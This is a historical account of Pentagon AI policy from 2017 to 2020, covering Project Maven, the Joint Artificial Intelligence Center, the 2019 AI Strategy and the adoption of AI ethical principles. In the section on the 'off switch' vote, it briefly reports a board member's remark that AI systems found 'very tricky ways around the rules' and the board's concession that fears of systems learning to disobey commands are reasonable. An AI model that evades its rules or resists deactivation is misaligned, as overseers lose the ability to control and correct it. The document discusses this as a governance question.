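# Pentagon AI policy after Jim Mattis: the 2019 AI Strategy and the AI ethical principles

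## Pentagon AI work under Mattis, 2017 to 2018

Jim Mattis, a retired Marine Corps general, was US Secretary of Defense under President Donald Trump from January 2017 to the end of 2018. During that time, the US Department of Defense (DoD) began its first big effort to use artificial intelligence (AI) in warfare, founded a central AI office and wrote its first AI strategy. Most of the results became public after he left: a summary of the AI Strategy in February 2019, ethics recommendations from a board of outside advisers in October 2019, and the AI Ethical Principles that DoD adopted in February 2020.

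The deputy secretary runs much of DoD from day to day, and two successive deputies, Robert Work and Patrick Shanahan, issued the orders that set up the main AI offices. Mattis did not sign them. Some of the ideas behind the offices were older than his term.

### What Mattis inherited

DoD had funded AI research for decades through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which works on technology that may be years from use. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan (2019) told a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* that DARPA's job was the next wave of AI research, which he contrasted with getting existing AI into the field. Jack Shanahan, an Air Force officer who shares a surname with the deputy secretary, ran DoD's two main efforts to field existing AI, both of which began after Mattis arrived.

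DoD already had a policy on autonomous weapons. In November 2012 Ash Carter, then deputy secretary, signed Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Human Rights Watch, in its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), described it as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without human intervention. The directive's central rule requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force.

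The directive is not a ban. Three kinds of system can go through DoD's ordinary approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a human operator has selected;
- autonomous weapons under human supervision that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attack, so long as they do not select humans as targets;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as some electronic attack, against equipment.

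Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, must approve anything else before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these requirements, except the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

The policy may not have constrained anyone much. Near the end of Mattis's term, the Center for Public Integrity reported in *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* that no weapon had yet gone through the special review, and that officials were still confused about what "appropriate" meant. Officials had re-examined the policy in late 2016 and decided it needed no major change. The only amendment under Mattis, in May 2017, updated titles and references.

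Carter became secretary in 2015, with Work as his deputy, and the Defense Innovation Board (DIB) launched under him in April 2016. The DIB is an advisory committee of technology executives and academics. It can only make recommendations, and it began with a renewable two-year mandate, according to *'Exciting, Crucial' Time in Artificial intelligence Development, Official Tells Innovation Board* (Ferdinando, 2018). Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who was then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, was a member.

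In October 2016, three months before Mattis took office, the board published its first recommendations. One, quoted in GovAI's *JAIC*, was that DoD should create "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied research in AI and machine learning.

### Project Maven

Work stayed on as deputy secretary for the first months of the new administration and started its first AI programme. According to Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI On Intel Data* (2017), drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Work wanted software to review some of it.

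According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, the idea came from Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon. A colleague of Cukor's paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The demonstration was crude, with a white dot appearing on the screen whenever a particular object came into view, but it impressed Work.

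On 26 April 2017 Work signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first task was to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. It was to organise the labelling of footage, build or buy algorithms that could learn from it, find the computing power, and fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. The Department of Defense said the team would focus first on 38 classes of objects. Jack Shanahan directed the project and Cukor ran it from day to day. Work had the team report directly to him and update him monthly, and his memorandum gave Mattis no role.

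Maven began with six people and cost about $70 million in 2017, out of a $600 billion budget. Accounts of how well it worked differ sharply. During the project's first year, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote of its "frankly incredible success" against ISIS. Manson's later reporting, based on hundreds of interviews, is much less flattering. The team got algorithms to Somalia by the end of 2017, but the special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software's detections flickered on and off because it analyzed each frame of video separately. Operators later found some uses for the software, though more than half of its detections were still wrong. In one raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen.

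### The National Defense Strategy and Mattis's own remarks

Mattis was meanwhile saying publicly that DoD had fallen behind. On a West Coast tour in August 2017 that included Amazon and Google, he told a *WIRED* reporter that his department needed to do more with AI, in an exchange that OODA Loop reproduced. The White House's National Security Strategy that December also named AI as a technology critical to growth and security, C4ISRNET reported.

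Mattis set out his priorities in the National Defense Strategy of January 2018. The public version, the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), made competition with China and Russia the main concern in place of terrorism. It listed AI among eight technologies, ranging from advanced computing to biotechnology, that the department expected the country would need to win future wars.

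The National Defense Strategy argued that much of this technology would come from commercial companies, so rival states and armed groups could get it too, and the US could lose its accustomed military lead. Under the heading *Modernize key capabilities*, it said DoD would "invest broadly" in military uses of autonomy, AI and machine learning, including the rapid application of commercial breakthroughs. These short passages gave later officials something to build on. Jack Shanahan described the AI Strategy as an annex to the National Defense Strategy.

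Military writers often separate the character of war, which changes with technology, from its nature, which they take to be fixed. In February 2018, a reporter on Mattis's flight home from Europe asked him whether AI changed that. C4ISRNET's *AI makes Mattis question fundamental beliefs about war* (2018) dates the exchange to 17 February. In the Department of Defense's *Press Gaggle by Secretary Mattis En Route to Washington, D.C.*, Mattis replied that he was "certainly questioning my original premise" that the nature of war would not change. He said he had no answers yet and looked to the innovation board for people who had thought about it for 20 years.

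### The protest at Google

Cukor had wanted Google for Maven from the start because he thought it had the best AI researchers in the world. Google's cloud computing division took the work. When employees elsewhere in the company found out, they wrote a letter of protest, which more than 4,000 of them had signed by May 2018, according to Klare's *Pentagon Seeks 'Ethical Principles' for AI Use*. They wrote that helping the government with military surveillance "and potentially lethal outcomes" was "not acceptable".

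In June Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract. Within a week it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons, a commitment it dropped less than seven years later. Google's algorithms continued to support Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019.

The employees' fears about targeting had some basis. Manson found in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers had intended from the start to use AI to target people and objects, although Maven's algorithms at the time tagged objects in video and did not select targets or order strikes.

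DoD appeared to have lost little. Maven was cheap, and more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over Google's share. But officials worried about access to the leading AI researchers, who worked for consumer technology companies. The traditional weapons makers could not replace them. An internal memorandum sent to about 50 officials on 28 June, and later obtained by the Center for Public Integrity, said, "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative." It warned that DoD could not compete with its adversaries without winning over the experts it depended on.

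Chris Lynch, who ran a DoD unit that recruited technologists for short tours, said DoD would go ahead anyway, but with less capable people building a less capable product, and that mistakes might follow. Joshua Marcuse, the DIB's executive director, said China could conscript its experts, while American ones "have to choose to work with us".

Some of this alarm looks excessive in hindsight. Microsoft and Amazon were willing to work on Maven, and Palantir, a data analysis company, built the platform at its centre. In 2018, though, nobody at the Pentagon could be sure that the protest would stop at one company. The administration had been discussing whether to tell the military's weapons engineers more plainly that Directive 3000.09 did not forbid autonomy. The protest led it to put that discussion aside, at least for a time, and seek the DIB's support first.

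### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

On 27 June 2018, the day before that memorandum circulated, Patrick Shanahan, who had succeeded Work as deputy secretary in July 2017, ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). Its purpose, according to the order as quoted by the law firm Covington (2018), was "accelerating the delivery of AI-enabled capabilities", spreading their effect across the department and coordinating DoD's AI work. The JAIC was also to carry out the AI Strategy, which DoD sent to Congress the same month.

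The JAIC reported to Dana Deasy, DoD's chief information officer. Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018) reported that it was to launch its first set of large projects within 90 days and take over Maven. DoD had roughly 600 AI projects at the time and estimated that the JAIC would cost $1.7 billion over six years, according to Futurism.

The JAIC had less power than its funding suggests. Projects under $15 million stayed with the army, navy, air force or agency that owned them, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). Jack Shanahan told senators that the JAIC would coordinate larger projects but not control their execution or funding. The center could press the services to share tools, data practices and testing methods.

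Several people had a claim to the idea of the JAIC. At a public meeting in October 2019, Schmidt said the DIB was very proud of the JAIC, "which we had a little bit of a role in suggesting and promoting", according to an account on the website of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Schmidt had an interest in saying so, but the board's October 2016 recommendation supports his claim. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication, Mattis and other officials had said in April 2018 that such an office was coming. Congress also contributed. Jack Shanahan said DoD used language from the annual defence act, which became law in August 2018, to help frame the JAIC's roles.

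The Center for Public Integrity presented the JAIC as one of two attempts to repair relations with Silicon Valley, along with the ethics review that DoD requested from the DIB in July 2018. But the DIB had proposed the JAIC well before anyone at Google protested, so the dates don't support this as the reason the office was created. The protest may better explain the JAIC's choice of early projects, since disaster relief was among the first. Jack Shanahan also gave practical reasons for that choice, including the chance to reuse tools from Maven.

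### The May 2018 memorandum to Trump

Mattis's most direct known intervention on AI was a private memorandum to Trump in May 2018 asking for a national AI strategy. The *New York Times* obtained the memorandum and reported on it in late August. That report is the source of what is publicly known about its contents.

According to VentureBeat, Mattis told Trump that the United States was not keeping pace with China. Beijing had published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, partly by combining its military's efforts with those of companies such as Baidu and Tencent. Schmidt had been making a similar case in public since at least November 2017. He said Beijing planned to catch up by 2020 and pull ahead by 2025. According to C4ISRNET, he himself predicted that China would catch up with the United States within five years.

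Mattis also quoted an article on AI by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and asked for a presidential commission. The commission was meant to inspire a "whole of country" effort and make the United States a leader not only in defence but also in the "transformation of the human condition". *James Mattis Asks White House to Develop National AI Strategy* (Edwards, 2018) gives the same account of the request.

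On 10 May, the White House announced a select committee to advise on AI research across government. Mattis's memorandum followed shortly afterwards, according to MeriTalk. Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, nine months after the memorandum and after Mattis had left.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the defence act of August 2018. Schmidt later became its chairman and Work its vice chairman. No evidence rules out that Mattis's request for a commission influenced Congress, but none of the three press accounts of his memorandum connects the two, although all of them appeared after the act became law. The commission credited Congress with its founding in NSCAI (2020), and Jack Shanahan described it to senators as an example of DoD's partnership with them. The memorandum was not yet public when Congress acted, so any influence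 would have been private.

### Mattis's departure

Mattis resigned in December 2018 after disagreements with Trump, chiefly over the treatment of allies. Patrick Shanahan became acting secretary at the start of January. The AI work then stood as follows:

- Finished: the National Defense Strategy, and the AI Strategy, which Congress had received but the public had not seen. Maven was running at more than 60 sites.
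- Under way: the JAIC, where Jack Shanahan took charge only around the new year, and the DIB's ethics review, whose recommendations the board had expected to send to Mattis.
- Only requested: the national AI strategy and the presidential commission.

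## The AI Strategy, signed in June 2018 and published in February 2019

Patrick Shanahan approved the AI Strategy in June 2018, the same month he ordered the creation of the JAIC. The document was secret. DoD first made a 17-page summary public on 12 February 2019, about six weeks after Mattis left, and Deasy and Jack Shanahan briefed reporters on it (FedScoop, *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence*, 2019).

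### The eight-month gap

DoD had meant to publish the strategy much sooner. Breaking Defense reported that in July 2018 Thomas Michelli, an acting deputy chief information officer, told a conference that the department was "about ready to announce" it. Defense One (2018) expected it shortly after a new cyber strategy, which Michelli said was only weeks away.

The delay in publication kept the strategy from the public but doesn't seem to have held up the department. In September 2018, Patrick Shanahan ordered the military departments to write their own annexes to the strategy, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

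Trump signed an executive order on AI on 11 February, and Jack Shanahan told senators a month later that DoD had released the summary "in support of" it. The Center for Public Integrity thought DoD was also trying to answer critics who found it careless about the risks of AI and others who found it too slow. Neither explains why the summary missed its date in the summer of 2018. The Google protest may have made officials cautious, but that is a guess.

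### The argument and the plan

In the summary, the Department of Defense defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. It expected AI to affect everything from combat operations to recruiting and health care.

DoD's main argument was that China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI, including for uses that raised questions about human rights, and that this threatened to erode America's advantage. It warned that if the United States failed to adopt AI, its weapons would become obsolete, its alliances would weaken, and it would lose access to markets, which would lower its standard of living. The summary contains no figures to support these claims. James Inhofe, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, went further on the morning of the release and told reporters that Russia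 and China were already ahead. He added that AI was not his top priority.

The Center for Public Integrity wrote that DoD described its use of AI "in solely positive terms". That is nearly right, but in one passage DoD concedes that new technology can bring "new forms of brittleness and error" into complicated work.

DoD's plan had five parts:

- **Key missions.** DoD would quickly launch projects in areas such as image analysis, maintenance and office work, starting with systems that relieve people of tedious tasks.
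- **A common foundation.** Units across the military would run their own experiments, using shared data, tools, standards and cloud computing.
- **Workforce.** DoD would train everyone from junior staff to senior leaders, recruit specialists and reward sensible risk-taking.
- **Partnerships.** It would offer universities longer-term funding, make contracting easier for companies, contribute to open-source software and work more closely with allies.
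- **Ethics and safety.** It would aim to lead in "military ethics and AI safety".

Brendan McCord, who helped write the strategy, explained the common foundation to Craig Smith, host of the podcast *Eye on AI*, in 2019. Each of DoD's roughly 600 AI projects had its own way of managing data and of developing, buying and deploying software, which was slow and expensive. McCord wanted the projects to stay decentralised but build on the same base.

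### How the JAIC was to work

The JAIC would build this base through projects, which DoD divided into two kinds. National mission initiatives dealt with urgent problems that several services shared, and the JAIC would lead them with experts on loan from elsewhere in the department. Component mission initiatives dealt with a problem in a single service or agency, which would run the project itself while the JAIC helped with funding, tools and advice.

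Predictive maintenance, one of the first national initiatives, shows how this was supposed to work. Software would use data on equipment condition to predict which critical parts were about to fail, so that crews could replace them in time and the right spares would be in stock. Jack Shanahan told senators that the JAIC was starting with the H-60 helicopters of the Army and its special operations forces, because there was enough data to train the algorithms and the JAIC could define what counted as a worthwhile return. It would then move on to other aircraft and vehicles, and other projects could reuse the tools. The Air Force and the Defense Innovation Unit, a DoD office that brings in commercial technology, were already working on prototypes for equipment such as the F-16 fighter and the Bradley fighting vehicle.

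Progress was slower than the strategy's language suggests. According to GAO, a JAIC logistics team did not demonstrate its first model for predicting which aircraft would need unusually long maintenance until February 2021.

Deasy defended the disaster relief project in a similar way. The project used AI to find the edges of wildfires in video of very large areas, and he told reporters that much of this work would be useful elsewhere in DoD.

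The JAIC couldn't make the services use its tools. It had received less than $90 million by February 2019, and its staff were military personnel on loan. Deasy said its success would depend on whether it could get the services started faster than they would on their own.

### The ethics and safety pledges

DoD's first pledge was to write principles for the military use of AI, after consulting academics, companies and experts from other countries. Meanwhile, it pointed to Directive 3000.09 as existing guidance. FedScoop called the principles the biggest piece of the strategy still missing. The DIB was working on them, and Deasy and Jack Shanahan said DoD would keep working in the meantime. Jack Shanahan said his teams already considered human judgment, the law and accountability from the first day of any project.

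DoD also pledged to fund research on AI that was less prone to accidents, unexpected behavior and bias, and more resistant to hacking and to spoofing, in which an adversary feeds a system inputs designed to fool it. It would continue to fund research on explainable AI, which lets users understand the basis for a system's output. This pledge added little because DARPA was already funding such research.

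DoD also said it would consider "emergent effects", which arise when two or more systems interact. Testing each system on its own could miss these effects, which is a problem for a military that plans to use AI widely. DoD also promised to develop and share new testing methods for both civilian and military systems.

Internationally, DoD promised open discussion and joint research on AI safety to reduce the chance of accidents and miscalculation. It also promised to advocate "a global set of military AI guidelines" and discuss them with other armed forces. It did not say what the guidelines should contain or whether it hoped to include China and Russia.

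The final pledge was to look for ways to use AI to reduce civilian casualties. DoD reasoned that commanders with a better picture of the battlefield can do more to protect noncombatants. This depends on accurate software, and Maven's early algorithms were often inaccurate.

None of these pledges came with a deadline. The Center for Public Integrity noted that DoD promised to use AI only when it was safe, but did not define precisely what that meant. In a collection of expert reactions from the National Security Institute at George Mason University (NSI 2019), cybersecurity executive Bryson Bort saw a conflict between working slowly through ethical questions and encouraging troops to experiment in the field.

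### Reactions and reviews

The other experts in the NSI collection were mostly favourable. Jamil Jaffer, the institute's founder, called the plan well thought out but said much would depend on how DoD carried it out. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, was more doubtful. Its *The White House and Defense Department unveiled AI strategies. Now what?* (2019) described details of funding and execution as "noticeably absent" from both the summary and Trump's order.

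Michelli had promised in July 2018 that the strategy would show DoD "moving dollars and resources" to AI, but neither the classified version nor the summary gave figures. GAO's auditors read both and found that DoD discussed resources only in general terms. A JAIC official told them that DoD had not yet determined the resources when it issued the strategy.

Two long reviews followed. In December 2018 Jack Shanahan asked RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for DoD, to assess how well the department could build or buy AI, test it and use it on a large scale. The researchers held 59 interviews in DoD, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in universities. They also wrote six historical case studies and analysed DoD's AI spending in an annex that is not public.

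*The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) concluded that DoD was "significantly challenged" in every area it examined, including organisation, data and the ability to attract talent. The strategy gave no starting point or measures of success, so DoD had no good way to judge its progress. The JAIC had no power to stop projects that conflicted with the strategy, and many interviewees were unsure what the JAIC was for. The services also had different priorities, with the Army's annex focusing on AI for military operations and the Air Force's on data and infrastructure.

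In findings that bear directly on the safety pledges, Tarraf and colleagues judged that existing testing methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI would perform well and safely, especially in systems where a failure could be dangerous. They noted that the problem was not unique to DoD. As of 2019, they expected AI to be in large-scale use for administrative work within five years, but expected most AI in weapon systems to take more than ten.

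The JAIC sponsored the study and stood to gain from its main recommendation, to give those responsible for spreading AI the authority and money to do it. But the researchers also criticised the JAIC for failings such as having no five-year plan. MeriTalk reported that Deasy called the study a "thorough and thoughtful critique". The study did not test the strategy's central claim about China and Russia. In a shorter account, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the researchers explained that comparing DoD with other countries was outside their mandate.

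In a March 2022 review, GAO checked the AI Strategy against a checklist of ten things that a complete strategy should include. The strategy fully covered four (its mission, its goals, ethical values and the workforce) and partly covered the other six. For instance, DoD listed risks but did not say how it would deal with them. GAO then applied the checklist to nine related strategies and plans, including the services' annexes. None fully covered resources or risks. Four did not cover resources at all, and five did not cover risks at all.

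GAO gave the good mark for ethics because DoD had made ethics and AI safety one of its focus areas. The auditors checked whether DoD had addressed the subject, which is much easier than checking whether it had kept its promises.

Part of the problem was that DoD had told the services to discuss the strategy's objectives in their annexes, but had not told them to cover things like resources, risks or measures of performance. DoD accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations and by August 2026 had carried out six, several of them through the strategy that replaced this one in 2023. The seventh, which GAO still lists as open, is to set out who is responsible for what when DoD's organisations work together on AI. Officials expected to finish that in April 2027.

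### Mattis, McCord and Congress

The summary's main section opens with a quotation from Mattis's National Defense Strategy that calls for "a culture of experimentation and calculated risk-taking". The summary doesn't name Mattis, but it doesn't name Trump, Patrick Shanahan or any other official either.

Some evidence from the time suggests that Mattis cared about the strategy. Michelli said in July 2018 that Mattis was making AI strategies a priority because they could strengthen DoD's defences against cyber threats (Jackson 2018, *Thomas Michelli*). This was a subordinate's remark, reported second-hand, and it doesn't show that Mattis contributed any ideas. Mattis's May 2018 memorandum to Trump concerned a national strategy, not DoD's own.

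According to the Center for Public Integrity, Mattis often said that his main goal was to make the military "more lethal", including through AI, but the summary does not use the word. DoD may have chosen its wording with companies and universities in mind, since Deasy mentioned lethality to reporters when he listed what the JAIC should support.

GAO credits the chief information officer's organisation with developing the strategy. How much of it McCord wrote is uncertain. Smith introduced him as the person who wrote it, while a biography published by the think tank Brookings calls him "an author". McCord had served on submarines and led a team at an AI startup when he heard Carter, then secretary of defense, say that DoD was at an inflection point with AI. He told Smith he took this as a "clarion call". He joined the Defense Innovation Unit as head of machine learning, helped manage Google's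 part of Maven, and then worked on the strategy and the JAIC.

McCord never mentioned Mattis in an interview of almost an hour, although Smith didn't ask about him. McCord traced the strategy's working methods to Silicon Valley and to earlier national security projects, in which a small team took on a specific problem, delivered something quickly and then expanded it. His account is evidence that Carter influenced his decision to join DoD, but he said little about who influenced the strategy after that.

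Congress also addressed AI strategy in Section 238 of the defence authorization act that became law on 13 August 2018. Section 238 required the secretary to coordinate DoD's work on AI and put a senior official in charge of it. The official had to develop a strategic plan and complete a study of AI within a year. Patrick Shanahan had approved the AI Strategy and created the JAIC before the act became law, so the act cannot have prompted either decision, though officials may have seen drafts of the bill. GAO nevertheless treats Section 238 as the law that mandated the strategy.

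Section 238 had more effect on what came next. The description of the JAIC's roles used some of its wording, and it led Jack Shanahan to commission the RAND study. By October 2019 DoD had made him the senior official that the act required.

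## The AI ethical principles, from the July 2018 request to adoption in February 2020

The DIB had already been working on AI principles for seven months when DoD promised them in the February 2019 summary of its AI Strategy. McCord announced the project on 11 July 2018, in a talk about the JAIC at a public board meeting in Mountain View, California. According to C4ISRNET, he said that "DoD is asking" the board to help develop the principles, and that he expected them later that year.

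### Who made the request

Mattis himself made the request to the Defense Innovation Board, according to Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board to Explore the Ethics of AI in War* (2018). Klare's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019) gives the same account and adds that Mattis acted after the revolt at Google. After Mattis had left, however, Marcuse, the board's executive director, said in Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (January 2019) that the demand came from within DoD, particularly from Deasy, the chief information officer. He said Mattis had given it his "full and enthusiastic" support.

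The board's own publications don't settle the matter. *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board's October 2019 report, says only that DoD's "leadership" gave the board the task. The report's much longer supporting document also ties the work to Section 238 of the defence act, which gave DoD's senior AI official a duty to help develop ethical policies. But the act became law a month after McCord's announcement, so it can't have prompted the request.

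Marcuse ran the board's staff and was probably best placed to know. His account is also compatible with the others. The DIB advises the secretary, so a reporter could fairly describe a request that Deasy wanted and Mattis approved as coming from Mattis. None of these accounts quotes an order that Mattis signed. This evidence suggests that Mattis backed the project but that Deasy more likely started it.

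Marcuse told Defense One that a published list of principles would address many of the concerns that technology companies had raised about working with the military. The principles would also fill a gap in policy. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that DoD had a policy on autonomy in weapons but none on the rest of its AI. Klare saw the project partly as an answer to campaigners who wanted a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons.

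### The study

Schmidt gave the work to the board's science and technology subcommittee. Its members wrote the report with Heather Roff, an outside expert who had published on human control of autonomous weapons. DoD set up a working group to help them, made up of people from about 25 of its own organisations and from partner countries.

The board planned three closed discussions with experts, each paired with a public session where anyone could speak. It held the first discussion at Harvard in January 2019, during a federal government shutdown. The board has to announce its public meetings in the Federal Register, whose office was closed, so it cancelled the public session. It held both events at Carnegie Mellon University in March and at Stanford in April. So many experts wanted to attend the Stanford discussion that the board split them into two groups.

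The board drew on more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments. The participants included Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist; Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI; an adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross; and an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Klare also took part, and McCord and Work gave interviews. The board noted that these people did not necessarily endorse the result.

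More than 20 DoD generals, admirals and senior civilians then cross-examined the draft, looking for ways the principles might interfere with operations. The board also held a classified "red team" session to look for weaknesses, and a tabletop exercise based on realistic policy scenarios and intelligence about possible uses of AI in war.

The work took longer than planned. McCord had hoped for principles in 2018. In October 2018 the board spoke of finishing within nine months, and by January 2019 it was aiming for its June meeting. It finished on 31 October 2019, and the recommendations went to Mark Esper, by then secretary of defense. The shutdown may have caused some of the delay, but the last expert session was in April, so drafting and review probably caused most of it.

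### The vote and the off switch

The Defense Innovation Board voted on the principles at Georgetown University in Washington, with 12 members taking part, five of them remotely. The members argued mainly about the "off switch question" before approving the principles unanimously, according to the board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019).

The argument was about the last of the five principles, which says AI systems should be governable. In its draft, the subcommittee asked for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behaved in unintended ways. Danny Hillis, a board member who had built AI systems, wanted to add the word "human". He told the meeting that such systems had found "very tricky ways around the rules" he set for them, according to CSET's *Ethical AI standards for DoD unveiled at Georgetown*. The board settled on "human or automated disengagement or deactivation".

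Because of the "or", an automatic cut-off would be enough, so the wording guarantees less human control than it seems to. Michael McQuade of Carnegie Mellon, who presented the principles, told reporters that the board took no position on whether a person, ordinary software or another AI should control the switch. In Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019), Milo Medin, a Google executive on the board, suggested simple safeguards such as conventional software with fixed rules that monitors the AI, or hardware that makes certain actions physically impossible.

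The board also considered requiring that DoD be able to disable every AI system completely, but decided against it. In a footnote to the supporting document, it explained that DoD already has systems without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI "could constrain the Department". It conceded in the same footnote that worries about systems learning to disobey commands "are not unreasonable".

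### Two older sources

The first principle requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment". The Defense Innovation Board took the phrase from Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, well before Mattis became defense secretary. The board called the phrase "a standard to continue using" and quoted a statement that American diplomats made at international talks on autonomous weapons in 2016. The diplomats had defended the word "appropriate" because the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon, the mission and the surroundings, such as whether civilians are nearby. The board extended this standard from the use of force to everything DoD does with AI, including personnel management and health care.

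In a footnote, the board cited memoranda by Esper and Mattis on ethical conduct to show that DoD already had an ethical framework. Mattis's memo, the Department of Defense's *Ethical Standards for All Hands* (2017), is a single page dated 4 August. He told all employees to "play the ethical midfield", meaning that they should take the initiative but stay well away from the sidelines, where one misstep would put them out of bounds. The memo doesn't mention AI or any other technology, and nothing in the five principles comes from its wording. Bertuca (2017), in *Pentagon says Mattis' new ethics memo not tied to any specific incident*, reported that a Pentagon spokesman described it as general guidance that Mattis had been considering for months.

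### The twelve recommendations

Along with the principles, the board made twelve recommendations on how to carry them out. Three would have changed how DoD makes decisions about AI:

- The deputy secretary should set up a senior steering committee to oversee the AI Strategy and check that AI projects are consistent with the principles.
- The JAIC should sort DoD's uses of AI by their ethical, safety and legal risks. DoD could then adopt mature technology quickly where little could go wrong, and apply more scrutiny elsewhere.
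- DoD should improve its testing methods and build new testing facilities for AI where necessary.

The board wrote that DoD's traditional testing methods were "insufficient" for some kinds of machine learning, such as systems that keep learning after deployment. It thought that thoroughly testing many AI systems working together might be impossible.

Most of the other recommendations concerned training and research. One was to study how AI might affect deterrence and the escalation of conflicts. Another was for the JAIC to advise the secretary on how to make the principles official and lasting.

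### Adoption and the changes in wording

DoD was free to ignore the board's draft, but it took less than four months to adopt the principles in its own words. On 18 February 2020, *Pentagon to Adopt Detailed Principles for Using AI* (Tucker, 2020) reported that the policy would follow the draft closely. DoD announced the policy on 24 February.

In the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, Esper said that the United States and its allies "must accelerate the adoption of AI", and that the principles would strengthen DoD's commitment to high ethical standards. Schmidt praised Esper's leadership and commended Deasy and Jack Shanahan for championing the effort, but didn't mention Mattis. DoD put the JAIC in charge of coordinating the work that followed, but the announcement doesn't mention a steering committee.

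The main differences between the two versions are these:

| Principle | DIB, October 2019 | DoD, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" use appropriate judgment and answer for development, deployment, use "and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" use appropriate judgment "and care" and answer for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to "avoid" unintended bias that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | Deliberate steps to "minimize" unintended bias |
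| Traceable | "Technical experts" have an appropriate understanding of the technology | "Relevant personnel" have it |
| Reliable | A well-defined "domain of use", with tests of safety, security and "robustness" | Well-defined "uses", with tests of safety, security and "effectiveness" |
| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid "unintended harm or disruption"; "human or automated" shut-off for "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Systems can detect and avoid "unintended consequences"; ability to shut off systems that show "unintended behavior" |

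Jack Shanahan attributed most of the differences to lawyers, who wanted to make sure the language suited the department, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). In some places DoD made the text firmer by changing the board's "should" to "will", and in others it removed material.

The removal of "outcomes" is probably the most important change. The board wanted DoD to hold people responsible when they design, buy and test a system, when they use it in combat, and after the fighting, when DoD may have to punish violations of the law of war. McQuade told reporters that nobody could say "the machine screwed up, oh well". The adopted wording requires personnel to show judgment and care, which is a standard for their conduct, not for the results. The law of war still applies, so a commander who breaks it is no safer than before. The change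 would matter if nobody broke the law, as in an airstrike where the crew followed every procedure but the software was wrong.

The change from "human beings" to "DoD personnel" also narrows the first principle. The board had wanted responsibility to be clear from the start of a project, including among vendors and contractors. On its face, the adopted text doesn't cover vendors or contractors.

DoD's edits to the bias principle weakened it in one way and widened it in another. DoD changed "avoid" to "minimize", which is weaker because a biased system can meet the standard if DoD has reduced the bias as far as it can. The new wording may also be more realistic, since the board itself wrote that all AI systems have some bias and that some bias is useful, for example in a system meant to pick out enemy fighters and not civilians. The board chose "equitable" over the more common word "fair" because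 the military does not want fair fights. DoD also cut the words about harm to persons, which widened the principle to cover bias that hurts nobody but removed the reason for having it.

The board had expected this principle to matter most outside combat. One of its examples was software that helps choose whom to promote, which could repeat past prejudice if it learned from past promotions. The board wanted personnel to have a way to dispute such a tool's conclusions about them, but neither version of the principle includes this.

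The change to traceability looks like an improvement, because an expert's understanding is of little use to an officer who has to decide whether to trust a system. The board had argued elsewhere in its supporting document that commanders, operators and legal advisers needed to understand their technology, and "relevant personnel" can include all of them. DoD still has to decide who is relevant and how much understanding is appropriate. Both versions also call for data sources and methods that others can inspect. The board suggested recording how each dataset was collected and what it was for, logging who used a system, and holding a review after each deployment.

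DoD kept the board's demand for testing throughout a system's life but replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness". Robustness usually means that a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. A system can be effective in a test and still fail when an enemy tries to fool it. The principle still mentions safety and security, so testers have grounds to look for such failures, though less explicit ones.

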